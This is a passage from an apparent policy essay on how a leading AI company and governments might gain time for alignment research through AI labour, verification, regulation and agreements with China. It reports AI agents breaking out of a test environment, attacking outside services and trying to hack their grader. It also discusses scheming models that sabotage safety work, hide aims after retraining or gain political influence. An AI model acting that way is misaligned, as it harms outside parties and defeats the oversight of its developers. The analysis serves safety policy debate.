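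The disagreement matters a great deal for the ten-year delay in Greenblatt's Plan A, but very little for a company with a lead of months. In seven of Bostrom's eight scenarios with changing rates of progress, a 20% risk calls for a pause of 3.6 months to 1.3 years once AGI is available. Many leads would run out before such a pause ended. Bostrom even considers spending a lead one of the more attractive kinds of pause, because it needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up.

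### Research by AI or by enhanced humans

All these estimates assume that researchers, with or without help from AI, can make steady progress on alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject that assumption. They think even today's most brilliant people are not clever enough to solve the problem. As Carlsmith describes their plan, humanity should use the time gained to enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the enhanced researchers.

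Human enhancement would take far longer than any lead provides. Scientists would have to learn how to enhance people, then do it, and then wait for those people to do the research. AI could speed up some of the biology, but the new researchers would still think at human speed and there would be few of them. If the method were genetic, they would also need years to grow up before starting work. Carlsmith expects the whole process to take more than a decade.

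Whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, might be faster. Emulated researchers could work at computer speed and be copied many times. But Carlsmith thinks the technology is still far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest, with very low confidence, that it might take three to five years after powerful AI arrives, given enormous amounts of AI labour and a budget that could reach trillions of dollars. They consider it almost hopeless for a company with a lead of a few months.

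Carlsmith prefers to use the time for alignment research by AI systems. He expects AI systems that can do this research to arrive sooner than emulations, and thinks there is a good enough chance of making those systems safe. Enhanced humans might also seek power, and they would probably have to work on real AI systems eventually. But even a fivefold speed-up is of little use to a company that can't tell whether its AI systems' research is good.

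The two views also imply different times to stop. If AI systems can do useful alignment research, a developer gains by waiting to stop until they are good at it. If only enhanced humans can solve the problem, waiting loses most of that advantage, and every step towards stronger AI adds danger. The best time to stop is then as early as possible, and a lead of a few months helps only if governments use it to agree on a much longer halt.

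## How AI labour could buy time

Greenblatt and Larsen's proposal that a company use AI labour to gain more time depends on four claims:

1. AI labour becomes plentiful before AI is too dangerous to use.
2. Developers can trust AI systems with this work.
3. The work really does gain time.
4. It achieves more than the same labour would in safety research.

If the four claims are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. But each claim can be true for only some tasks, so the argument may still hold for part of the work.

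### The tasks

Greenblatt and Larsen name six kinds of work that AI systems could do to buy time.

| Work | How it could gain time |
|---|---|
| Help with non-proliferation | Fewer rivals get advanced chips, models and methods |
| Cyber offence and defence | Rivals find it harder to steal the leading model, and a state could disrupt their projects |
| Surveillance and verification | Governments can find hidden data centres and check that others keep an agreement |
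| Weapons research | A state gains the means to deter or stop a rival's project |
| Industrial growth | A richer country can afford a longer delay and build more chips |
| Demonstrations | Officials see what AI can do and how it can go wrong |

Proposed uses of AI labour also include policy work, earning money to fund the other work, and running AI services that help keep deals between governments stable. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith adds that AI systems could negotiate, design commitments that other parties can check, and help developers forecast the results of their own decisions. He expects progress to come from many small improvements and thinks the search for one decisive act is misleading.

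However, small gains don't always add up. If a rival has to wait three months for chips and, at the same time, three months for a method it failed to steal, the leader gains three months, not six.

### Whether useful AI comes before dangerous AI

Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for the stage at which AI can greatly improve safety work and restraint but can't take control from humanity, given the precautions in place. He is unsure that there will be one. AI may be too dangerous by the time it is useful enough, or it may improve so fast that developers pass through this stage before they can benefit from it. The overlap between useful and dangerous skills is especially large for the work of buying time, since an AI that can disable a rival's data centre or win over a government has much of the skill it would need to seize power.

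The sweet spot may also differ from task to task. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help states coordinate before it can do alignment research. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that AI may become very useful for military, cyber and surveillance work only at a level well beyond what they call initial transformative AI. They use that term for AI that either makes AI research staff more than three times as productive or can do almost all of a senior research engineer's job. In that case, AI would speed up the race before it could help slow it down. A company would have to choose between pausing with AI that can't buy much time and building the stronger AI it wanted to delay.

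The evidence on what AI agents can do mostly fits that order. IFP, an American think tank, reviewed it in August 2026 and found the clearest progress in software and AI research. The length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, has doubled roughly every seven months. If buying time required AI that could handle tasks four times as long as AI research requires, that AI would arrive 14 months later at this pace, after most leads had ended. In one open-ended project on an AI safety problem, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time.

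IFP found less clear evidence on AI's judgement about which experiments are worth trying, although Anthropic's models have quickly become better at problems without a clear specification. Progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work, which includes much of the work of buying time. A diplomat can't run a negotiation over and over to see what works, and a new missile or factory needs physical tests.

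Cyber work already looks like an exception. IFP reports that in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Models that can do this without being asked could probably help a government attack or defend networks now, so the harder problem in cyber work may be trusting them.

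### Whether developers can trust the work

In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra described a dilemma in which people either check all of the AI systems' work, which slows it down, or give the systems enough power to take over. In June 2026 the founder of Resolution, a new safety nonprofit, told the podcast host Reed that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

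A scheming AI system would have reason to sabotage this work as well as safety research, because extra time gives people a better chance to catch it. Carlsmith worries that it would sabotage both while still working well on making AI more capable. If it deliberately botched a negotiation or overlooked a data centre, this would be hard to tell apart from an honest mistake.

Using AI labour to buy time also means deploying AI systems outside the laboratory. Greenblatt and Larsen list policy, strategy, verification, weapons research and industrial growth as extra areas in which a developer would have to keep its systems under control. Among the threats before handoff, they rank AI systems gaining political influence third, behind tampering with future models and sabotage of safety research. A system that briefs officials every day on AI policy has an obvious opportunity to gain such influence.

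The objection is weaker where people can check results without trusting the system that produced them. For example, one group of AI systems could try to hide a simulated data centre from another group, and the developer would only have to count how often the second group finds it. Greenblatt and Larsen think much verification work is suited to contests like this. Strategic advice is not, because nobody can score it until years later. A cautious developer would therefore start with tools that people can test and leave strategy and persuasion mostly to humans.

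### When a government would accept a delay

Even excellent tools gain no time unless somebody uses them, and for most of these tasks the user is a government. A government that weighed the matter purely by costs and benefits would accept a delay if:

risk reduction it believes in × what is at stake > forgone benefits + expected loss to rivals + cost of checking

Forgone benefits are the growth, medicines and other gains that stronger AI would have brought during the delay. The expected loss to rivals is the chance that a rival gets ahead multiplied by how bad that would be. The drawbacks of checking include the cost of inspectors and equipment and the risk that inspectors learn secrets.

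Suppose a government values everything at stake at 1,000 units and believes a delay would lower the risk of losing it by 2 percentage points. The delay is then worth 20 units to the government. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Value of the delay | Forgone benefits | Loss to rivals | Checking | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 24 | Refuse |
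| Believed risk reduction rises to 3 points | 30 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 24 | Accept |
| Expected loss to rivals falls to 4 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 18 | Accept |

AI labour could help produce demonstrations, which might convince officials that the delay would prevent more harm. It could also improve verification tools, which would make checking cheaper and reduce the expected loss to rivals by making it harder for them to cheat. The government in the example would accept the delay once it believed in a reduction of just over 2.4 points, so it doesn't need a dramatic change of mind.

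The government acts on its own estimate of the risk reduction, which may be far from the true value. If officials think that AI poses no risk of catastrophe, the left side is zero and they will refuse any delay that has a downside. They may also count only what happens to their own citizens, or only what happens before the next election, which makes the stake smaller.

The value of a delay also depends on what the rival does, as Carlsmith shows with an example of two countries. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Holding back then raises the risk by 10 points if the rival is racing, but lowers it by 40 points if the rival is holding back too. If avoiding extinction is worth 1,000 units, holding back is worth −100 in the first case and +400 in the second, before counting any other downsides.

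Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt. Each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. In an ordinary arms race, modelled as a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by building more weapons whatever the other does. If AI is a stag hunt, work that lets each government see what the other is doing could gain far more time than it would just by making checking easier. But Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the risk may race whatever it expects the other to do.

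### Restraint as a political problem

Carlsmith raises an objection to relying on AI labour for restraint, which he calls "an especially political problem" compared with alignment research because it depends mainly on what people and institutions want and decide. Extra labour doesn't speed up those decisions the way it speeds up experiments. A thousand AI systems could draft an agreement with China in an afternoon, for example, and the two governments might still take a year to decide whether to sign it.

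He replies that new technology changes which political choices are available. In the example above, if AI labour cut the cost of checking from 6 to 1, the total cost would fall to 19, and officials who believed in a reduction of only 2 points would accept the delay without changing their minds about AI. But if they believed in a reduction of half a point, the delay would be worth only 5 to them. That is less than the forgone benefits of 8, so they would reject the delay even if checking cost nothing. AI labour can therefore help most where officials already take the risk fairly seriously.

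Carlsmith also expects political will to change as AI starts to transform people's lives, and he points out how much governments can do once they take a threat seriously. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. If a crisis produces that kind of will, verification tools and plans that AI systems had already prepared would let governments act sooner.

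Governments would also need the capacity to act. According to Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap*, governments could respond better to dangers from AI by using AI themselves, but hasty adoption could speed up arms races or leave less time for safety research. An AI system that helps a ministry read inspection reports can also help it plan a faster weapons programme.

The objection is strongest for agreements and weakest for work that a company can do alone, such as protecting its models from theft. The company's AI systems can find and fix security holes, and each month they delay a theft adds a month of lead time without requiring anyone else's consent.

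### Industrial growth and money

Industrial growth could buy time by making a delay easier to sustain. A richer country can pay for inspections and offer money or technology to countries that cooperate. People may also be less impatient for stronger AI if current AI is already improving their lives. In his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said GDP could double every year even during the slowdown of Plan A.

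A government can reduce forgone benefits without waiting for an industrial boom. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government in a letter to prepare for "pacing" automated AI research. IFP responded by proposing that, above certain danger thresholds, companies move staff and computing power away from the riskiest research. Some of these resources would go to safety work and some to spreading existing AI, for instance in new scientific tools. The public would then lose only what newer models would have added.

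Growth could also lengthen a lead by giving the leader more computing power. By the catch-up formula, a leader gains one more halving time, or about eight months on the central estimate, if it doubles its computing power relative to its rival's. If both double their computing power, the leader gains nothing.

Forecasters disagree widely about how fast AI could expand industry. Forecasts mentioned in Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to a peak of more than 1,000% a year. Sceptics point out that growth in rich countries stayed near 2% through the arrival of electricity, television and the internet. People who expect explosive growth reply that AI and robots could do all the work of making more AI and robots, from mining to chip production, so growth would no longer depend on the number of human workers. Cotra leans towards faster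 growth, and thinks AI systems might control enough machines to do all this work within a year or two of outperforming every human expert at remote work.

Even if she is right, industrial growth would come too late to help a company with a six-month lead. It would matter more under an agreement lasting years, but it would also create a reason to race. At 2% growth, falling a year behind leaves an economy 2% smaller than it would have been, but if output doubles every year, it leaves the economy half the size. A government that fears being left behind would therefore estimate a much higher expected loss to rivals. The new factories and power plants could also be used to train the next generation of AI as soon as the delay ended, or sooner if the government changed its mind.

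Earning money has similar problems on a smaller scale. The company has to sell access to strong models, which gives rivals more outputs to copy from, and investors will expect it to keep growing. Success should make the company somewhat more careful. According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a reasonable developer that can already make fast progress gains less from going faster, so it should spend more on safety, but this effect is weak in practice.

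A lack of money may not be the obstacle anyway. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, at least $84 million a year, which is tiny next to what the leading companies spend on chips. A company could easily fund similar work, but it can't buy a government's consent to a delay in the same way. Industrial growth therefore has the weakest case of the six kinds of work as a way to buy time, unless governments have already agreed on how to use what it produces.

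### Buying time or doing safety research

Even if AI labour can buy time, the same labour might do more good in safety research. People debated the same choice for human researchers before AI could do either job. In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, Akash (2022) argued that about half of alignment researchers should work on delay.

The argument for buying time is that a delay helps every researcher at once. Suppose there are 300 alignment researchers and ten years left. One of them could contribute ten years of research, or could match that by delaying AI by 12 days, since all 300 would gain the extra time. Linch, a commenter on the post, replied that perhaps 30,000 people were working to advance AI. If one person working to delay AI can only cancel out the work of one developer, ten years of effort delays AI by about three hours, a hundredth of what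 is needed. The argument then depends on one person's work slowing many developers at once, for example through a policy change that affects thousands of them.

For a company with AI labour, the comparison looks different, because the labour is already there and the company has to decide how to divide it. Suppose it moves a share of the labour from safety research to buying time for the whole of its pause, and that safety research slows down in proportion. It comes out ahead if:

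months gained > original lead × share moved ÷ (1 − share moved)

If a company with a six-month lead moves a quarter of its labour away from research, it has to gain two months to make up for the slower research, because eight months at three quarters of the speed equals six months at full speed.

| Share of AI labour moved | Gain needed with a 3-month lead | With a 6-month lead | With a 12-month lead |
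|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| 25% | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

For a company with a six-month lead, a project that takes a quarter of the labour and has a one in three chance of gaining six months would just break even on average. A company with a shorter lead needs a smaller gain, but it also has less time for the work to pay off. For example, a verification system that takes a year to build would not help a company whose lead ends before it is finished.

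The table probably overstates how much lead time the company needs to gain. Where human review limits safety research, some of the AI labour adds very little to safety. Suppose losing a quarter of its AI labour cuts the company's safety research by only 13%, as it would if output grew with the square root of labour. A company with a six-month lead would then need to gain about four weeks instead of two months. Other people, such as security engineers or government inspectors, would have to check the work on buying time, or it would compete with safety research for the same scarce reviewers.

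Some work both makes AI safer and buys time. When researchers catch a model scheming, they learn how to prevent it and gain evidence to show officials. For this reason, Greenblatt and Larsen include part of the work of buying time under their research on misaligned models. A company would do well to start with this research and with security against theft, and to move more AI labour to the other tasks only once AI is good enough at them. For weapons and surveillance, AI may not be good enough until after the pause should have begun.

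In practice, AI labour may go towards making AI more capable, leaving less for both kinds of work. According to 80,000 Hours' *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*, the companies said they would redirect AI labour to protective work once AI was automating their research, but as of October 2025 none had committed to a particular share.

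## Persuading governments to pay for lead time

A company can divide its own AI labour as it likes, but only a government can make the company's rivals slow down too. This matters most in the United States, where the leading companies often have similar capabilities and one that pauses alone may be overtaken within weeks. If a law slowed every American company at once, their nearest rival would be Chinese, and they could use their lead of a few months for safety work.

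### What governments can pay with

Money is probably the smallest sacrifice governments would make for lead time. A government can hire inspectors or buy chips for safety research, and either would cost far less than AI companies spend on data centres.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links roughly 40% of the US stock market to expectations about AI. A credible slowdown could therefore shrink voters' savings long before they noticed any delay in new medicines.

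To prove to another country that it has slowed down, a government may also have to reveal secrets, such as where its data centres are and what its unreleased models can do.

A government may also have to give up some military advantage, because armed forces use the same companies' models. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security, the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on its classified networks. If those companies slow down, the military waits longer for its next models.

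The effect on political capital is the hardest to estimate. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A president who slows AI may lose such donors but might please voters. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

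### Evidence that might raise the price they will pay

A demonstration of dangerous capability shows officials what a model can do. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Software makers can check whether such flaws are real, so officials did not have to take Anthropic's word for the danger. But such a demonstration shows only that a model is powerful, and an official may conclude that the country needs more such models soon.

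Laboratory examples of misaligned models are better evidence that AI is hard to control. For instance, researchers can train a model to pursue a hidden aim, test whether the usual safety checks catch it, then repeat the experiment and report how often the checks fail. A sceptical official can fairly reply that the researchers trained the bad behaviour in themselves. The evidence is stronger if the behaviour appears in ordinary training and other laboratories find it in other companies' models.

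Nobody can call a real incident staged. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the attack as one of his two main reasons for wanting a slower pace. He points out that the agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them, and he worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also admits that people can easily dismiss the incident because nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage. A more harmful incident would be harder to dismiss, but it might come too late to be useful as a warning.

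Incidents also persuade officials only if the officials trust the company reporting them. Amodei met Trump at the White House on 29 September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) quotes one official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

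### What people asked for in 2026, and what they got

Officials had plenty of evidence in 2026, and AI companies' staff and leaders repeatedly asked for help in slowing down.

| Event | Request | Result by early December | Lead time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter from AI company staff | International work on tools for slowing AI | Nothing directly | None |
| Amodei's September call | Evaluators inside companies, joint limits on pace, talks with China | A voluntary accord on audits, and steps towards an incident hotline with China | None |
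| Amodei's November proposals | A law with waiting periods and power to block training | No law, but Anthropic adopted a short wait of its own | None so far |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Information from Anthropic and OpenAI | Still developing in late October | None |
| Government review of powerful models | Early access for officials | Delays to some releases | Perhaps a little |

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Willison (2026) reports that its 1,324 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.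 That made the letter easier to sign, but even if the signatories had got everything they asked for, they would have gained no time until a government used those tools.

Amodei went further on 12 September. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time, but he now believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. He wanted government support for the limits partly because some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general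 direction.

The government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and said they would work to stop their systems from hacking into other systems. The same day, Trump repeated his support for rapid data centre construction.

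In December the companies and Trump's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI. An auditor might find a problem that leads a company to pause, but the decision would still be the company's. The accord could help later, since a government that wanted a slowdown would need people inside the companies to verify it.

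The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, could act without waiting for Congress. It can demand documents and testimony from companies, and Curi reports that by late October it was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. The inquiry could reveal incidents the companies would not have disclosed, which might make other officials more willing to act. But consumer protection law is poorly suited to setting the pace of research. If the FTC forced costly changes only on American companies, it could shorten their lead over China.

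### Where the government did act

The US government did the most when it saw a specific security threat. Axios credits the Mythos disclosure with pushing the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how officials then stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing, a restricted programme, and told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models temporarily. It also describes how officials, when they felt left out of a decision, put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 that took it off the market altogether until Anthropic satisfied them that its safeguards worked.

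An executive order on AI and cybersecurity then directed the National Security Agency to define which models raise national security concerns. It also set up a voluntary process that gives officials about four weeks to examine a model before its release. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks fought the original version but won only a slight delay and a shorter review. Leicht thinks Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mattered more to the outcome, and that he became involved because small banks feared cyberattacks. The government seems to have responded more to banks' near-term concerns than to researchers' concerns about superintelligence.

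Delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily delay development, however, because the developer can still use the model to build the next one while officials examine it. The delay might lengthen the developer's lead slightly, because rivals can't study the model or train on its outputs until it is public. It could also make the developer's position more dangerous, since its strongest systems would be in use inside the company while few outsiders knew what they could do.

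Leicht expects visible danger to bring more government control of this kind, whoever is in office, and worries that power will concentrate in the intelligence agencies. Much of the information would then be classified, and outside researchers would find it harder to argue for a delay. A government that controls AI could also slow it down, but it may prefer to use the technology.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

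On 30 November Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider measures to pace the frontier. He wants to slow AI development, but still calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Under the speed limit, a company that built a much more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

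The company could continue research with its older models during the 90-day wait, so the wait would delay progress much less than a 90-day halt to research after every new model. The wait would set the company back more as AI research speeds up, because a three-month-old model would then be further behind the newest one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are the middle values of wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably cause shorter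 delays.

Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In Lifland's model, it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay may still improve safety more than those few days suggest, since a company that secures its model before training it is less likely to lose its lead through theft.

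If the law applied only in the United States, American companies would keep their positions relative to each other but lose some of their lead over China. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months could erase the three-month gap between the best closed models and the best Chinese open-weight one, unless China also slowed because it had fewer new American models to learn from. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

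Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would restart research and go as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei's plan would require a government to give up much less, which may make it easier to pass. But if Lifland is right about how long alignment will take, Amodei's plan would gain only a small part of the time needed.

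Other companies published their own requests on the same day as Amodei. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by then eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's September essay, with no new laws and no real enforcement. The November proposals were only days old in early December, so it is too soon to say they have failed. The midterm elections will also change the balance of power in Congress, where calls for restrictions are growing.

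### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes rules to serve its own interests. In September he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, which had drawn new attention to AI risk (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). In October he attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic that treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. He warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He said that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of the November proposals, but that the rules would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses now use.

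Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. An in-house team of evaluators is a minor expense for Anthropic but might ruin a firm of 20 people. If the rules apply above a fixed number of computing operations, they also cover more companies every year as chips get cheaper. Lawmakers could address both problems by raising the threshold over time or by applying the rules only to companies near the frontier. They would still have to decide what to do about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which safety advocates also consider dangerous.

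The charge fits the waiting period less well. A company gains most from using its newest model for research if that model is the best in the world, so a waiting period would slow the leader more than a startup. But a leader may welcome a rule that slows everyone. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked for the race to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that AI companies need regulation but doubts that they should design it. A company's self-interest doesn't make its proposal wrong, but it gives officials reason to discount what the company tells them about risk. Evidence from people who gain nothing from a slowdown should therefore persuade officials more.

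Anthropic has also made its position harder to understand. In June it called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In October its bill would have let federal law override state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed, and one of its policy officials then withdrew parts of the bill. Curi found that lawmakers of both parties were losing patience with AI executives who alternate between predicting prosperity and predicting doom. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". If a government has stopped believing a company, louder warnings may not persuade it to pay more for a delay.

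### Whether showing power starts a race

A demonstration that AI is dangerous also shows that it is powerful, and a government may respond by racing harder. The Manhattan Project is a warning of this. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, made the same comparison and said that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

Governments have responded to nuclear danger both by racing and by cooperating. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed the Soviet Union what the United States could do to it. Stalin ordered a crash programme, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed both governments that they could end up in a war that neither wanted, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty against most nuclear tests.

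The record of 2026 is also mixed, with the US government competing in AI and taking precautions at the same time. In April, Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. The next month, the US military agreed to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The White House says that an order Trump signed in June was meant both to strengthen cybersecurity and to keep the United States the global leader in AI. These events don't prove that Mythos caused a race, since the military already had reasons to want AI and its agreements probably took more than a month to negotiate. In the same period, the government began reviewing models before release, and by September it was taking steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

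What officials learn from a demonstration probably matters more than how impressive it is. If they learn that AI can break into a rival's networks, they will value a delay more but also fear losing to the rival more. In the invented example from the previous section, suppose a demonstration raised the value of a delay from 20 units to 30 but doubled the expected loss to rivals from 10 to 20. The total downside would rise to 34, more than the delay's value, and the government would still refuse. A demonstration that its own AI might not obey could raise the value without raising that loss, because a rival would have no use for a system it couldn't control either. A company that wants a delay should therefore focus more on demonstrating failures of control than hacking ability, and do so for both governments if it can.

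### When evidence of scheming is not enough

Suppose a company catches its best model secretly trying to copy itself onto outside computers. This might not persuade an official to pay for lead time, even if the company's safety team expects it to. The official could think that the company trained its model badly and that its competitors would do better. The company would probably retrain the model, and the behaviour would probably stop. The official would have no easy way to tell whether retraining had removed the model's hidden aim or only taught the model to hide it better.

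An official who accepted that the problem was general would support a delay only if they also believed that it would help solve the problem and that China wouldn't use the time to catch up. As in Carlsmith's stag hunt, an official who expects China to build dangerous AI anyway may prefer to take the risk with an American system.

The Hugging Face attack is the closest thing to a real test so far. Many AI agents acted together against their developer's wishes, and outside investigators examined the incident. The attack helped persuade Amodei and even Altman, who had been a leading advocate of faster progress. In response, the government got a promise from the companies to try to prevent such attacks. VandeHei and Allen also cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer think their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to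 stop training new ones. A single laboratory result is unlikely to slow the industry if alarm among the people who build the systems hasn't yet done so.

Governments could give such evidence more influence by deciding in advance how to respond to it. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could lengthen the waiting period without asking Congress again. If Congress also specified in the law which test results should trigger a longer wait, a discovery of scheming would lead to a delay by default, and opponents would have to argue for lifting it. Without such a rule, supporters of a delay would have to win a new political fight after every discovery.

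### Honest persuasion and AI lobbying

A company with plenty of AI labour could use it to lobby for a delay. AI systems could write briefings for every member of Congress, answer questions at any hour and prepare demonstrations for each committee. This lobbying would be honest if the company gave officials true evidence that they could check, including the evidence against a delay, and told them who produced it. Getting around officials' judgement, for example by hiding who is speaking or playing on a private fear, would be manipulation.

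A demonstration can mislead officials even if every statement in it is true. If a model misbehaves in one trial out of a thousand, and the company shows officials only that trial, they will badly overestimate the risk. The company should report all thousand trials, and let officials choose some of the tests or have an independent body run them.

Even a very persuasive AI system might change little in Congress. A senator also hears from advisers, party leaders, donors and the other side, and persuading the senator that AI is dangerous doesn't provide the votes for a law. AI might have more influence on the public, or on junior staff who have to summarise a difficult subject in a day. Opponents of a slowdown could use the same systems, and many of them have more money. Officials who received thousands of polished AI-written appeals from both sides might learn to ignore them all.

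Manipulation could also backfire. If officials discovered a secret campaign for a delay, they would have good reason to distrust the evidence behind it, and Sacks's charge would look much stronger. This risk, along with the danger that a misaligned system would gain political influence, is a reason to leave conversations with officials to people, who can be held accountable for what they say.

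## Lowering the cost of an agreement to slow down

An agreement with China could last years, while a lead lasts months, but each government would have to accept the risk that the other cheats. The less a government can see of its rival's work, the greater that risk and the more it stands to lose by joining.

### When slowing down is the best reply

The stag hunt in Carlsmith's example is based on extinction risks of 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Governments also care about who holds power afterwards. Suppose, using invented values, that yours rates a surviving world it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 40, one neither dominates at 70, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first.

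| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You race | 33 | 50 |
| You hold back | 16 | 63 |

If the rival races, you do better by racing too, but if it holds back, you do better by holding back, because a 90% chance of a world worth 70 beats a 50% chance of one worth 100. Neither side then has a reason to change course, so the example is still a stag hunt.

It becomes a prisoner's dilemma, with racing the better choice in both columns, if your government values a shared world at only 50. Mutual restraint is then worth 45, which still beats the 33 from a race, but either side could get 50 by breaking the agreement. Holding back is the best reply to a restrained rival if:

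90% × value of a shared world > 50% × value of a world you lead

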